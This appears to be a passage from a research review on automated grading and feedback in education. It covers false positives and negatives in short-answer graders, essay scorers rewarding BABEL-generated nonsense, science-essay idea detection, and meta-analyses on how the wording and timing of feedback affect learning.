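A grader can also be accurate on sincere answers and still accept some insincere ones. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tested a medical exam grader that had performed almost as well as human markers on real answers. They gave it artificial answers that imitated those of students who didn't know the material, and it accepted some of them. When the researchers added examples of such answers to its training data, labelled as wrong, it accepted far fewer, with little change in its accuracy on real ones. Because the test used artificial answers, it can't show how often students exploit this weakness.

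### When the grader marks a wrong answer right

False positives can occur even when students aren't trying to deceive the grader. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied how these errors affect learning among students who took the Illinois course in autumn 2021. After exclusions, the study included 29 students in interviews and 36 in an online survey.

Each student first answered practice questions, eight in the interviews and six in the survey. To produce enough grading errors, the software always marked two questions right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. The course's usual grader marked the rest. Students saw sample answers after every question, as they did on their homework.

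They then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions without any feedback, earning 25 cents for each right answer. In most cases, the researchers had reversed an operation in the code, for example by changing "<" to ">". People marked these answers, so a student couldn't score well just by satisfying the automated grader.

The study was a quasi-experiment. Researchers can't randomly assign a student to receive a false positive, because the student has to write a wrong answer first. They instead compared wrong answers that the software had marked right with wrong answers that it had marked wrong, and did the same for right answers. Their statistical model adjusted for differences between students and questions, including how confident the student was about each question. It gave these estimates:

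| Practice answer and mark | Chance of a right answer later: interviews | Chance of a right answer later: survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong, marked right (false positive) | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right, marked right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right, marked wrong (false negative) | 61.7% | 36.3% |

A false positive lowered a student's chance of answering correctly later by 11.5 percentage points in the interviews and 20.9 in the survey. When students got the later question wrong after a false positive, their new answer contained the same mistake or more mistakes 60% of the time.

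This is partly because students spent less time on the feedback. In the survey, they averaged 4.8 seconds on it when the software correctly marked them wrong, and 1.4 seconds less when it marked a wrong answer right. Many interviewees said they usually skipped the sample answers when their answer was marked right. One said that without reading them, the reaction would have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

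Reading the samples didn't always help, because students were also reluctant to see an error in an answer the grader had accepted. In the survey, students recognised their mistake an estimated 75% of the time when the software marked the answer wrong, but only 20% when it marked the answer right. In the interviews, the figures were 73% and 37%. The difference remained when the researchers compared students who had spent equal time on the feedback. Some interviewees read a sample that contradicted their answer and decided that the two were similar.

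Students who did recognise the mistake were more likely to get the later question right. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a tick should come with reasons, such as which words in the answer made it specific enough. Students might then notice if the grader had credited something they hadn't written. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if students read the explanation.

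The survey gives only weak evidence for Li and colleagues' proposal to direct warnings about false positives mainly at stronger students. False positives did seem to hurt stronger students more. Among students who expected an A, the chance of a right answer later fell from 45% to 19%, compared with a fall from 24% to 11% among the others. But the chance fell by more than half in both groups, and the weaker students' chance could not fall as far because it started lower.

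The later test was unaided, but it came straight after practice and used nearly the same questions, so it mainly measured whether students had corrected a particular mistake. It doesn't show how much a false positive matters by the end of a course, when a student may have met the same idea many times.

### When the grader marks a right answer wrong

False negatives had no clear effect in the interviews, but in the survey they cut the chance of a right answer later from 67.0% to 36.3%. Li and colleagues think the interviews protected students by making them explain why they thought their answer was right or wrong. If so, a grader could ask students to give the same explanation before they change a rejected answer.

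The survey result rests on only 19 false negatives, and the interview result on 37. Students also chose their own format, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Explaining an answer plausibly protects against a false negative, but a proper experiment is needed to test this.

The students' later answers suggest that false negatives mostly affected their wording. Of the 23 wrong answers that followed a false negative, 22 still showed a correct understanding of the code. In a practice answer, one interviewee included the phrase "from list x", which correctly specified the input, as the course required. When the software marked the answer wrong, the student concluded that the phrase was unnecessary, left the equivalent detail out of the later answer and got that one wrong.

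### Which mistake to prefer

A designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would correctly accept the answer that mentions "smallest", but it would also accept any wrong answer with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. Raising the threshold would do the opposite. No threshold could separate the first two answers in the table, because they have the same score, so separating them would require a better grader.

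The Illinois instructors chose a lenient threshold because they thought false negatives would do more harm to the course than false positives. Students' attitudes gave this view some support. Those who believed false negatives were common were more likely to call the grading unfair and be dissatisfied with the exams, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

For homework, where learning matters most, Li and colleagues recommend accepting more false negatives to reduce false positives. They argue that marking a wrong answer correct leaves the misconception in place, whereas marking a correct answer wrong mainly leads the student to change the wording. A student who gets a false negative also has a reason to read the feedback, and little to lose if the homework allows another attempt.

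Their survey figures make the choice less obvious. Each false negative lowered the chance of a later correct answer by 30.7 percentage points, and each false positive lowered it by 20.9. If all later answers count equally, a stricter threshold helps only if it prevents about three false positives for every two false negatives it adds (30.7 / 20.9 ≈ 1.5). By the interview figures, it would help even if it prevented one false positive for every two false negatives it added (5.4 / 11.5 ≈ 0.5). The case for a stricter threshold is stronger if a misconception about code matters more than a badly worded explanation, as it surely does in a programming course.

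Exams are different because staff can correct wrongly rejected answers afterwards. On this course, they re-marked every exam answer the grader had rejected but never took away marks it had awarded. A lenient grader reduces the re-marking and avoids upsetting students during the exam, but it also awards some undeserved marks. Essay feedback can contain false positives too, for instance when software praises a revision that hasn't improved the argument.

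### Why more attempts let more wrong answers through

Extra attempts seem like a simple remedy for false negatives, since a student can reword a right answer until the grader accepts it. In the autumn 2019 exam that Azad and colleagues studied, students had three attempts at the question. All the students who had a right answer rejected on the first attempt eventually got credit, and 73% of them needed only one more attempt.

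But extra attempts also gave wrong answers more chances to get credit. Among students who wrote at least one right answer, the share who got credit rose from 93.2% with one attempt to 97.7% with three. Among those who never wrote a right answer, it rose from 14.9% to 32.9%.

We would expect something like this from the grader's error rate. If each wrong answer had an independent 15% chance of acceptance, a student who submitted three would have a 39% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.85³), and a student who submitted ten would have an 80% chance. With unlimited attempts, acceptance would be almost certain. Real attempts are less independent, because the grader will often reject a mistake again when the student rewords it slightly, but the risk still grows with each new guess.

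Many students changed more than the wording. After the grader rejected a wrong answer, 58% of the next attempts had a different meaning, compared with 43% after it rejected a right one. Some of these students may have found their mistake, but Azad and colleagues thought many were taking "shots in the dark". Such systematic guessing is much like resubmitting a program until the tests pass.

Azad and colleagues suggest allowing two attempts, with a 10 to 30% penalty on credit earned on the second. They also found that a single attempt with a more lenient threshold would probably work better than extra attempts, because it could accept as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. By the spring 2020 exam, the course allowed only one attempt.

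## When students revise for an automated essay score, what improves?

The draft usually improves, at least by the software's own measure. There is much less evidence that students go on to write better essays without the feedback. A low score can lead students to rework an essay properly, but a high one often leads them to stop revising. Some changes that raise a score also do little for a reader.

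### How software turns an essay into a score

Ellis Page developed the first automated essay scorer in the 1960s. Software of that time couldn't judge whether a writer had chosen the right word, but it could measure the share of words that weren't on a list of common ones and use that as a proxy for good vocabulary. Perelman (2020) argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that scorers still worked in much the same way fifty years later.

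A well-known example is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate schools. As Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) explain in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, the software measures features such as grammar errors, sentence variety, organisation, and word length and rarity. It then adds them up using weights, much as the Illinois short-answer grader does with words. The developers choose the weights that best reproduce human raters' marks, and the match can be close. Ernst (2025), in *The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology on Improving Student Writing*, cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.81 between e-rater and human raters on the GRE. But an essay's content may have little effect on its score. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2008 study by Shermis and colleagues in which content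 explained only 1 to 6% of the variance in scores from Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater.

Content scorers instead look for particular ideas. PyrEval, which researchers have used for school science essays, starts from a small set of reference answers and makes a weighted list of the ideas in them. It splits a student's essay into simple statements and turns each one into a string of numbers, so that paraphrases of the same idea get similar numbers. It then records a 1 for each listed idea it finds and a 0 for each one it doesn't. An essay that contains the first, fourth and sixth of six ideas is recorded as 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Checking for ideas is much closer to what a science teacher cares about than measuring word length, but the record doesn't show how well the student connected the ideas.

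### Nonsense with a top score

In 2014, Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built a program to test whether automated essay scorers would give high marks to meaningless text. Their BABEL Generator takes up to three keywords and produces paragraphs of long, rare words in roughly grammatical sentences, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

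Perelman submitted BABEL essays to a GRE practice website, where e-rater scored them from 1 to 6. Of the 38 essays that got a score, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. The sentence about pendulums comes from an essay that got a 6. The word counts that Perelman lists in *BABEL Generator*, a web page about the project, suggest that length helped. The four essays that got a 4 were the four shortest, all under 540 words. Fourteen of the 21 essays with at least 950 words got a 6, compared with two of the 17 shorter ones. To make the longer essays, Perelman generated two texts from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together.

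This is good evidence that an essay didn't have to make sense to get a high score from e-rater. It is weaker evidence of what students do, since nobody could take the generator into an exam. On the real GRE, a human rater also scored every essay, and a second human scored it if the first disagreed with the software.

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, replied by generating more than 106,000 BABEL essays of their own. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, which had a new measure of coherence, gave lower scores on some tasks, but Cahill and colleagues agreed that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved. They therefore trained a separate detector to recognise BABEL essays. In a test on about 41,000 essays, it distinguished BABEL essays from real ones without error. On 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than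 100, and human raters had already given nearly all of those the lowest mark or judged them unscorable.

Perelman objected that the detector is unnecessary, because no student will submit a BABEL essay, and that the scoring formula still includes the features that rewarded the nonsense. His objection seems right but incomplete. Cahill and colleagues themselves say that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to catch.

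The evidence on milder tricks is mixed. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bejar and colleagues (2014) replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90% of the scores didn't change, so a student who memorises a few impressive words will probably gain little. But Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, because they have students memorise long, well-written passages that are somewhat off topic. Test developers still worry about such answers, and *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) deals with software for catching them.

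### How far scorers have changed

Many newer scorers use neural networks or large language models instead of a short list of features. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) notes that some test providers limit these models' influence on the score. The Duolingo English Test, for instance, divides writing into separate components and lets a language model's rating count towards only one.

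At least one newer scoring system does not reward the old trick of pasting a second copy of an answer after the first. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer built with GPT-5 models on 545 short answers about how to handle difficult situations with other people. Duplicating each answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, whereas the same trick had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale in an earlier neural scorer. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental still helped a little, raising the average to 3.28. Because Walsh and Ivan were testing their own company's product and the answers averaged only 54 words, we can't assume that an essay scorer would handle 900 words of padding as well.

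Newer scorers may also be worse than they seem at telling students which part of their writing to improve. Huang and colleagues studied 25 small language models as they scored English exam answers, some of which the researchers had spoiled in one respect, such as grammar. They found the pattern of internal activity associated with each criterion and measured how strengthening it changed the score. When an answer's grammar had been spoiled, strengthening the grammar pattern had almost the same effect on the score as strengthening the vocabulary pattern. These models had no training in following instructions or grading essays, so commercial scorers may separate the criteria better.

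Chatbots have also made Perelman's experiment less far-fetched for homework, since any student can now generate a fluent essay. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that e-rater has limitations when scoring essays that AI wrote or heavily influenced.

### How students respond to a score

Researchers often divide revisions into surface changes, such as corrections to spelling, punctuation and grammar, and substantive changes to what the essay says or how it is organised. In *Student Use of Automated Essay Evaluation Technology During Revision* (2016), Moore and MacArthur asked six students to think aloud while making both kinds of revision with MY Access!, a classroom program whose scoring engine had also been fooled by BABEL. The students were in a class of 12- to 14-year-olds at a small private school for children with learning, attention or behavioural difficulties.

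The program scored each essay out of 6 and gave two kinds of feedback. A tool called MY Tutor offered advice on content and organisation, but every student with the same score on the same kind of essay got the same advice. Another tool, MY Editor, flagged possible errors in particular sentences.

Low scores led to the best revisions. The three students who thought their scores were low turned to MY Tutor and made substantive changes. One of them, Meredith, made 12 of these changes in response to its advice, including adding dialogue and better transitions. Moore and MacArthur judged seven of the 12 to be major improvements and only one to be no improvement.

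Students with high scores mostly left their essays alone. JD, who got 5.9 on one essay and 6.0 on the other, made one surface change to each. JD had already submitted nine drafts of the second essay before the session, sometimes changing only a comma between drafts. The programmers who resubmit until the tests pass do something similar, but JD's changes were too small to teach much even if they raised the score.

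Another student, AJ, got a 6 and then tried to clear the flags from MY Editor. It had marked a "clause error" in a sentence about summer homework but didn't make clear what was wrong. AJ guessed at a correction, checked the flag and was satisfied to see it gone. In the new sentence, AJ proposed adding a book report to the book report. AJ made 15 surface changes to this essay, and Moore and MacArthur judged 10 of them unsuccessful.

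The prospect of a score also helped by encouraging revision. Five of the six students said they always reread and revised their work before submitting it, and one spent 35 minutes doing so during a session, although the researchers had asked the student to submit the essay first. Six students are too few to show how common any of this is, but they do suggest that average results may be hard to interpret, because the same score can lead one student to start revising and another to stop.

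Ernst tested whether readers prefer essays edited with sentence-level software suggestions. He ran student editorials through EasyBib Plus, a writing tool from the homework company Chegg, and accepted about 29 suggested edits per essay. Four college writing instructors then compared the edited and original versions of 80 essays without knowing that software was involved. They preferred the edited version only 24 times (30%), when chance would have given about 40.

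Two of the instructors chose the edited version 45% of the time, which is close to chance, while the others chose it 10% and 20% of the time. Ernst decided which suggestions to accept, whereas a student might have chosen differently or learned from choosing. The experiment is a reasonable caution against accepting every surface edit, but it took place in 2019, before chatbots, so it is a poor guide to what current tools would suggest.

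### Adding ideas and connecting them

PyrEval gives no credit for grammar or long words, so it should encourage students to improve their content. Researchers tested it with American eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old). The students used a simulation to design a roller coaster, then wrote an essay explaining the physics, such as why the first drop must be higher than the later hills.

*Revisions in Scientific Explanations Using Automated Feedback* (Cang et al., 2023) followed 241 of these students. The software looked for 15 ideas in each essay, and the next day it praised students for some of the most important ones and asked them to explain others. Only 87 students (36%) revised their essays. Students with more ideas left to add were somewhat less likely to revise: those who didn't had started with 4.2 detected ideas on average, compared with 4.9 for those who did.

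The researchers sorted the revisions into four types, and a student could make more than one. They then estimated how much each type changed the number of ideas that the software detected:

| Type of revision | Example | Share of the 87 students | Estimated change in ideas detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface change | Corrects the spelling of "kinetic" | 40% | +0.28 |
| Similar content | Adds a sentence on why a higher hill gives more potential energy, which the essay had already touched on | 57% | +0.54 |
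| New content | Adds that a heavier car has more energy | 26% | +0.30 |
| Integrated revision | Rewrites a sentence so that it links height to both potential and kinetic energy | 22% | −0.29 |

Only the estimate for similar content was statistically significant, and the four types together explained just 10% of the variation in students' improvement (R² = 0.10). When the researchers dropped the other three types and accounted for whether students had followed the feedback, similar content no longer predicted improvement. In a third model, the only significant predictor was which teacher a student had.

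Still, the pattern is what we would expect from how PyrEval works. If a student writes another sentence about the same idea, the software has a second chance to detect it. Linking two ideas it has already detected adds nothing to the score, because both already count as 1. Science teachers probably value linking ideas more than repeating them. Only 19 students made an integrated revision, though, so the negative estimate in the table could easily be due to chance.

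The feedback seemed to direct students' attention to the physics. Students who followed it were more likely to add similar content, while those who ignored it were more likely to make surface changes. But the gains were small. Among students who revised, the average number of detected ideas rose from 4.93 to 5.26, or about one extra idea for every three students.

Puntambekar, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Automated Assessments and Feedback*, report a larger rise, from 3.68 ideas in a first essay to 4.77 in a second and 5.05 after the 228 students revised the second. Most of the rise came between the two essays, when students received feedback and also did more experiments. The revision, made without new experiments, added 0.28 of an idea. Neither stage had a comparison group without feedback.

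Some of these gains may also come from clearer sentences rather than better physics. PyrEval had trouble finding ideas in sentences of more than 25 words, so a student might gain a point by splitting a long sentence in two. This is a useful writing habit, but the software would count an extra scientific idea even though the student had not added one.

### When the software credits an idea that isn't there

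A later version of PyrEval looked for six ideas in each essay and gave students a chart with a green tick beside each idea it found and an orange question mark beside each one it didn't. For *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues checked the charts of 60 students by hand. Of the 360 judgements, 91 were wrong. The software credited 67 ideas that weren't in the essays (false positives) and missed 24 that were (false negatives).

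Because of the false positives, the chart failed to show students many of the ideas missing from their essays. The researchers counted 148 ideas that were actually missing. The chart correctly marked 81 of these as missing and put a green tick beside the other 67.

Students acted on 22 of the 24 false negatives (92%) but only 15 of the 67 false positives (22%). They knew the feedback could be wrong, and the chart showed how confident the software was in each judgement. Students in the 2023 study of grading mistakes on short answers were also reluctant to question a tick.

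It isn't clear whether the false positives harmed learning in the physics unit. Students took the same multiple-choice physics test before and after the unit. Among the 34 with complete results who had received at least one false positive, those who left more of them uncorrected scored slightly lower on the second test, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). With so few students, the study could have missed a real effect. The students also spent weeks on experiments and other activities, which probably affected their scores more than one line of a chart did.

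In *Factors Influencing Students' Perceptions of Automated Feedback and Their Impact on Revision*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied 339 students who used the six-idea chart and also took part in a peer review activity. Of these students, 78.5% made substantive revisions, whereas most students in the study by Cang and colleagues didn't revise at all. This may be partly because teachers helped students use the feedback, although the two studies also counted revisions differently.

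Students with more ticks revised less, and each extra idea the software credited cut the odds of a substantive revision by 23.7%. For a student with a typical opinion of the feedback, the fitted equation gives about an 88% chance of a substantive revision after two ticks and 71% after six. This is partly sensible, since a student who has covered everything has less to add. But if the software wrongly credits ideas as often as it did in the earlier study, some of the students who stop will have been misled. Students with more ticks also rated the feedback as more useful, so high ratings are weak evidence that the feedback works.

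The researchers also warn that students may revise just to get a high score. They cite Moore and MacArthur, as well as a 2021 report by Lottridge and colleagues comparing how well older scorers and newer neural ones resist gaming. The PyrEval studies didn't measure how many students had this motive. A student who adds a sentence about mass because the chart has no tick beside that topic may be trying to satisfy the grader, learning some physics, or both.

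### Better drafts and better writers

For writing, an unaided test means a new essay on a new topic, written without feedback. Project Topeka offered American schools a platform for practising argumentative essays, and scored both revised drafts and new essays. Students wrote a first draft without help, then revised it as often as their teacher allowed, with instant scores and comments each time. Greene Nolan and Vang (2023) analysed the scores of 3,233 seventh and eighth graders, on a scale from 4 to 16, in *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing*.

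| Comparison | Students | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| First draft to final draft, first topic | 958 | +2.21 |
| First draft to final draft, second topic | 434 | +1.93 |
| First draft on the first topic to first draft on the second | 590 | +0.67 |

The last row is the closest to an unaided test. It suggests that students started their second topic with less than a third of the improvement they had made while revising the first (0.67 / 2.21 ≈ 0.30). This comparison is rough because the rows cover different groups of students.

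The platform may not have caused even the 0.67 gain. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much students would have improved from ordinary lessons. The same software also scored both essays, so a student who had merely learned what it rewarded would appear to have become a better writer.

There is some reason to suspect this. When 16 teachers marked 160 of the essays, they averaged 7.6 points, compared with 8.8 from the software. The gap was widest for language and style, followed by organisation. Teachers noticed that the software highlighted transition words even when they joined unrelated ideas. They also thought that its line-by-line comments led students to fix one sentence at a time, which could leave the whole essay incoherent. Some teachers had tried to work out its criteria and trick it, or had encouraged their students to try. The drafts may still have improved, because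 a generous marker can detect a real difference between two drafts.

Earlier research had similar results. Moore and MacArthur describe a 2014 study by Wilson, Olinghouse and Andrada of students in grades 4 to 8 who used the program Project Essay Grade. The students' essays improved from draft to draft, up to a point, but those they wrote on new topics were no better.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more encouraging. Ernst cites one by Graham and colleagues (2015), covering grades 1 to 8. Feedback from computers improved writing by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of a class to about the 65th percentile. Feedback from adults had an average effect of 0.87, and feedback from other students 0.58. Dey and colleagues cite three later reviews, by Nunes, Fleckenstein, Fu and their respective colleagues, which generally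 found that automated feedback can help students improve their writing.

These reviews are a good reason to reject the idea that automated feedback only teaches students to please the software. But an overall average can't show whether students keep the benefit, because it may combine studies of revised drafts with studies of new essays. The Topeka and Project Essay Grade results suggest that gains on revised drafts can be much larger than gains on new essays. To check whether its students' gains carry over, a school could have them write on a new topic with the feedback switched off, and ask teachers to mark the essays without knowing who had used the software.

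The most promising evidence of lasting benefit comes from feedback on content. Moore and MacArthur describe a study by Franzke and colleagues (2005) in which eighth-graders wrote summaries twice a week for four weeks. One group used Summary Street, a program that checks how well a summary covers the source text, and the other had only a word processor's spelling and grammar checks. Raters judged the Summary Street group's summaries better in organisation, content and style. The group also did better on a separate comprehension test, where students couldn't gain anything by satisfying the program. Summaries may suit this kind of software unusually well, because the source text determines which ideas belong in them, whereas two good argumentative essays on the same topic may have few ideas in common.

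## Which wording and timing of feedback lead to lasting learning?

Feedback that explains a mistake usually leads to more learning than feedback that only marks the answer wrong. The best timing is less certain. Immediate feedback saves time and seems to suit beginners, but students who get it at every step may not learn to find their own mistakes.

### Six responses to one mistake

Suppose that a tutor asks a student to expand 3(x + 4), and the student enters 3x + 4. The right answer is 3x + 12, because the 3 multiplies the 4 as well as the x. The tutor could respond in several ways:

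| Kind of feedback | Message (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Incorrect. |
| Correct answer | Incorrect. The answer is 3x + 12. |
| Explanation | The 3 multiplies everything in the brackets, so the 4 becomes 12. |
| Question | If x is 1, what is 3(x + 4)? What is 3x + 4? |
| Score | 1 out of 2. |
| Praise | Good try! You're such a hard worker. |

Researchers use the term "verification feedback" for feedback that only marks an answer right or wrong. Elaborated feedback also explains why the answer is right or wrong, or guides the student on how to proceed, so it can take the form of an explanation or a question.

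Each message leaves the student with different work. A student who sees only "Incorrect" has to find the mistake or guess again. One who sees the correct answer can copy it, and so can one who sees the explanation, which includes the 12 but also states the rule. The question contains no answer to copy, and a student who works it out gets 15 and 7, which shows that the two expressions can't be equal. But a student who doesn't see the point of the comparison may still be stuck.

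### Verdicts, answers and explanations

Telling students only whether an answer is right or wrong seems to teach them very little. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) combined 40 studies of computer feedback on individual questions. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations for saying whether the answer was right, 0.32 for giving the correct answer and 0.49 for elaborated feedback. The advantage of elaborated feedback was clearest for higher-order outcomes, which require more than recalling a fact.

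*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies of all kinds of feedback in education, from teachers and classmates as well as computers, and found an average effect of 0.48. It also sorted some of the effects by how much information the feedback contained. The table shows both sets of results, with the percentile an average student who got the feedback would reach in a comparison group that didn't.

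| Meta-analysis | Kind of feedback | Average effect | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Kleij and colleagues | Verdict only | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Van der Kleij and colleagues | Correct answer | 0.32 | 63rd |
| Van der Kleij and colleagues | Elaborated | 0.49 | 69th |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Reward or punishment | 0.24 | 59th |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Corrective | 0.46 | 68th |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | High-information | 0.99 | 84th |

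The categories don't match exactly. Corrective feedback typically combines a verdict with the correct answer. High-information feedback adds advice on how students can manage their attention, emotions or motivation while they learn. For the algebra mistake, such a message might explain the rule and then add, "Before you submit the next one, stop and check it by putting in a number for x."

The 0.99 figure is probably higher than a designer can expect. It comes from only 42 effects, and the studies behind it may differ from the others in more than their feedback. Across the whole analysis, studies that only compared students before and after found larger effects (0.63) than studies with a control group (0.42). Journal articles also reported larger effects (0.49) than dissertations (0.36), which suggests that researchers publish disappointing results less often. Half of the effects date from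 1985 or earlier, long before most of today's automated graders were built.

The effects also varied widely around these averages. In the computer studies, they ranged from −0.78 to 2.29 and tended to be smaller in primary and high schools, where many tutoring systems are used. In Wisniewski and colleagues' data, 17% of the effects were negative.

An older meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), found harm even more often. It combined 607 effects, including some from outside education. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Negative feedback did not explain these declines, since Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that its average effect differed from that of positive feedback.

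Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback can direct a student's attention to the details of the task, the effort it needs, or what the result means for the student as a person. They argued that feedback works less well as attention moves from the task towards the self. "The 3 multiplies everything in the brackets" keeps the student thinking about algebra, whereas "You're such a hard worker" may lead the student to think about being judged. The theory fits much of the evidence on praise, but Kluger and DeNisi called it preliminary, and the outcome they analysed was performance, which can improve without lasting learning.

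### How much to explain

Longer explanations aren't always better, because the best length for a feedback message depends on the format of the question. In *Elaborated feedback and learning* (2019), 107 undergraduates got either concise solution steps or just the key formula as a cue. The effect on learning depended on whether students chose from a list of answers or produced their own.

Connecting the explanation to the student's own work may help. Leite and Blanco (2020), in *Effects of Human vs. Automatic Feedback on Students’ Understanding of AI Concepts*, randomly divided a class of 90 programming students into two groups. Both groups received automated feedback on which logical steps were missing from their programs. Teaching assistants also showed one group which pieces of code had caused the problem, and commented on programming style. For example, when a student wrote a condition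 that could never detect an empty list, the assistant identified the condition and suggested two that would work.

Homework scores were almost identical (88.5% with the extra comments and 88.6% without), but the comments may have improved exam results. On an exam question that required using a search algorithm in an unfamiliar setting, students who had received the extra comments averaged 4.9 out of 10, compared with 3.2 for the others. They also did better on the first exam as a whole (75% versus 72%) and on the second (84% versus 80%).

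None of these differences was statistically significant, and the group without human comments did slightly better on two of the six later measures the researchers had chosen in advance. Leite and Blanco found a significant result on the second exam only when they looked at the middle half of each group, which they decided to do after seeing the grades. Any benefit from the comments did not show up in the homework scores.

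### Asking students to explain

A tutor can also ask the student for the explanation. Aleven and Koedinger (2002) tested this with a geometry version of the Cognitive Tutor. One group had to name the rule that justified each step, and the tutor checked the rule as well as the answer. The other group only solved the problems. The students who explained their steps did better on transfer problems, even when both groups had the same amount of time and the explainers therefore practised on fewer problems.

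Self-explanation probably helps because a student can get a number right without knowing why, but can't easily give the reason without thinking about it. For the algebra mistake, the tutor might accept 3x + 12 and then ask why the 4 changed. Having to explain their answers may have similarly protected the interviewees in the 2023 short-answer study from false negatives.

A self-explanation prompt adds another step that students can game. If the tutor offers a menu of four reasons and lets students keep trying, a student who knows nothing can find the right one within four attempts. In the algebra tutor that Huang and colleagues studied, suspected gaming was far more common on menu steps like this than on text boxes. Asking students to type the reason makes guessing harder, but the tutor then needs a short-answer grader, which will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

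### When constant feedback becomes a crutch

Feedback can improve performance during practice while teaching students to rely on it. In research on movement skills, this idea is called the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter set out in 1984. Feedback after every attempt guides students to the right response, so they have little need to judge their own attempts and may do badly once the feedback stops.

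In 1989, Schmidt, Young and colleagues had people practice a simple task, timing a quick movement. Some learned their error after every attempt, while others got a summary after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Longer waits generally made people less accurate during practice. Two days later, without feedback, the order had reversed, and the people who had waited longest were the most accurate.

The same thing could happen in algebra. A student who knows that a wrong line will turn red has no reason to check the line by putting x = 1 into both expressions. The student then has no habit of checking to rely on in a paper test, where nothing turns red.

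The evidence for the guidance hypothesis has weakened, however. In 2022, McKay and colleagues combined 61 papers on movement skills and found that giving feedback less often had no significant effect on performance, either during practice or on later tests. The results varied so much that a benefit is still possible, but a designer shouldn't remove feedback from a tutor based on the 1989 experiment.

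Very specific feedback may have a similar drawback. In 2004, Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx had people manage a simulated furniture factory and varied how specific the feedback on their decisions was. More specific feedback improved results during practice, but the advantage didn't last when people returned to the task later or the task changed. People given more specific feedback also explored less because they had less need to try different decisions, so they may have learned less about how the factory worked.

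A specific message can fix one answer without teaching the rule. If a student expands 3(x + 4) as 3x + 4, "Change the 4 to 12" applies only to that problem, while "The 3 multiplies everything in the brackets" also helps with 5(x + 2). The score for the first problem will be the same whether or not the student learned the rule. This limit of specific feedback is consistent with the finding that explanations work better than only marking answers right or wrong.

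### Immediate or delayed feedback

The strongest argument for immediate feedback is that it saves time. In 2001, Corbett and Anderson compared versions of a tutor for the programming language LISP. One version made students correct each error as soon as they made it. Another marked errors but let students decide when to fix them, and a third checked the work only when students asked. Students who had to correct errors immediately finished the exercises fastest, and all three groups did about equally well on later tests.

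Immediate feedback should matter most to beginners, who often can't tell that they have made a mistake. A student who believes that 3(x + 4) equals 3x + 4 may repeat the error on 20 problems before seeing any feedback. In the algebra trial that Vanacore and colleagues analysed, most students did slightly worse with delayed help, but students given delayed help also had fewer attempts, so the trial can't isolate the effect of timing.

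Many researchers have suspected that the best timing depends on the goal, with immediate feedback better for facts and procedures and delayed feedback better for deeper understanding. The 2015 meta-analysis found a pattern in this direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. Overall, delayed feedback was associated with smaller effects.

In *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*, Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned students at a Dutch institution of higher education to three groups. One group got the correct answer with an explanation immediately, another got the same feedback after a delay, and the third was told only whether their answers were right, also after a delay. The groups didn't differ significantly on a later test, but students spent longer reading the feedback when it was immediate. This is a practical problem for delayed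 feedback, because many students have stopped thinking about the question by the time it arrives.

A tutor can also give students a chance to find a mistake themselves before it steps in. In 2005, Mathan and Koedinger tested this in a tutor for spreadsheet formulas. One version corrected each mistake immediately. The other let students enter a faulty formula and see its results, and guided them through finding the mistake if they tried to move on without fixing it. Students who used the second version did better on later tests, including tests of transfer. They practised checking their work but still got help with mistakes they missed, which may be why the delay helped here but had no effect in the Dutch study.

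### Comments about the task at hand

Automated feedback can be generic, with the same comment for every answer that gets a certain score, or contextualised, with comments that refer to the particular task. *The Effect of Automated Feedback on Revision Behavior and Learning Gains* (Zhu, Liu and Lee, 2019) compared the two in an online course unit on climate change, where software scored students' written scientific arguments and gave them feedback. The study used log files to track what students did next. It found that contextualised comments helped learning more than generic ones.

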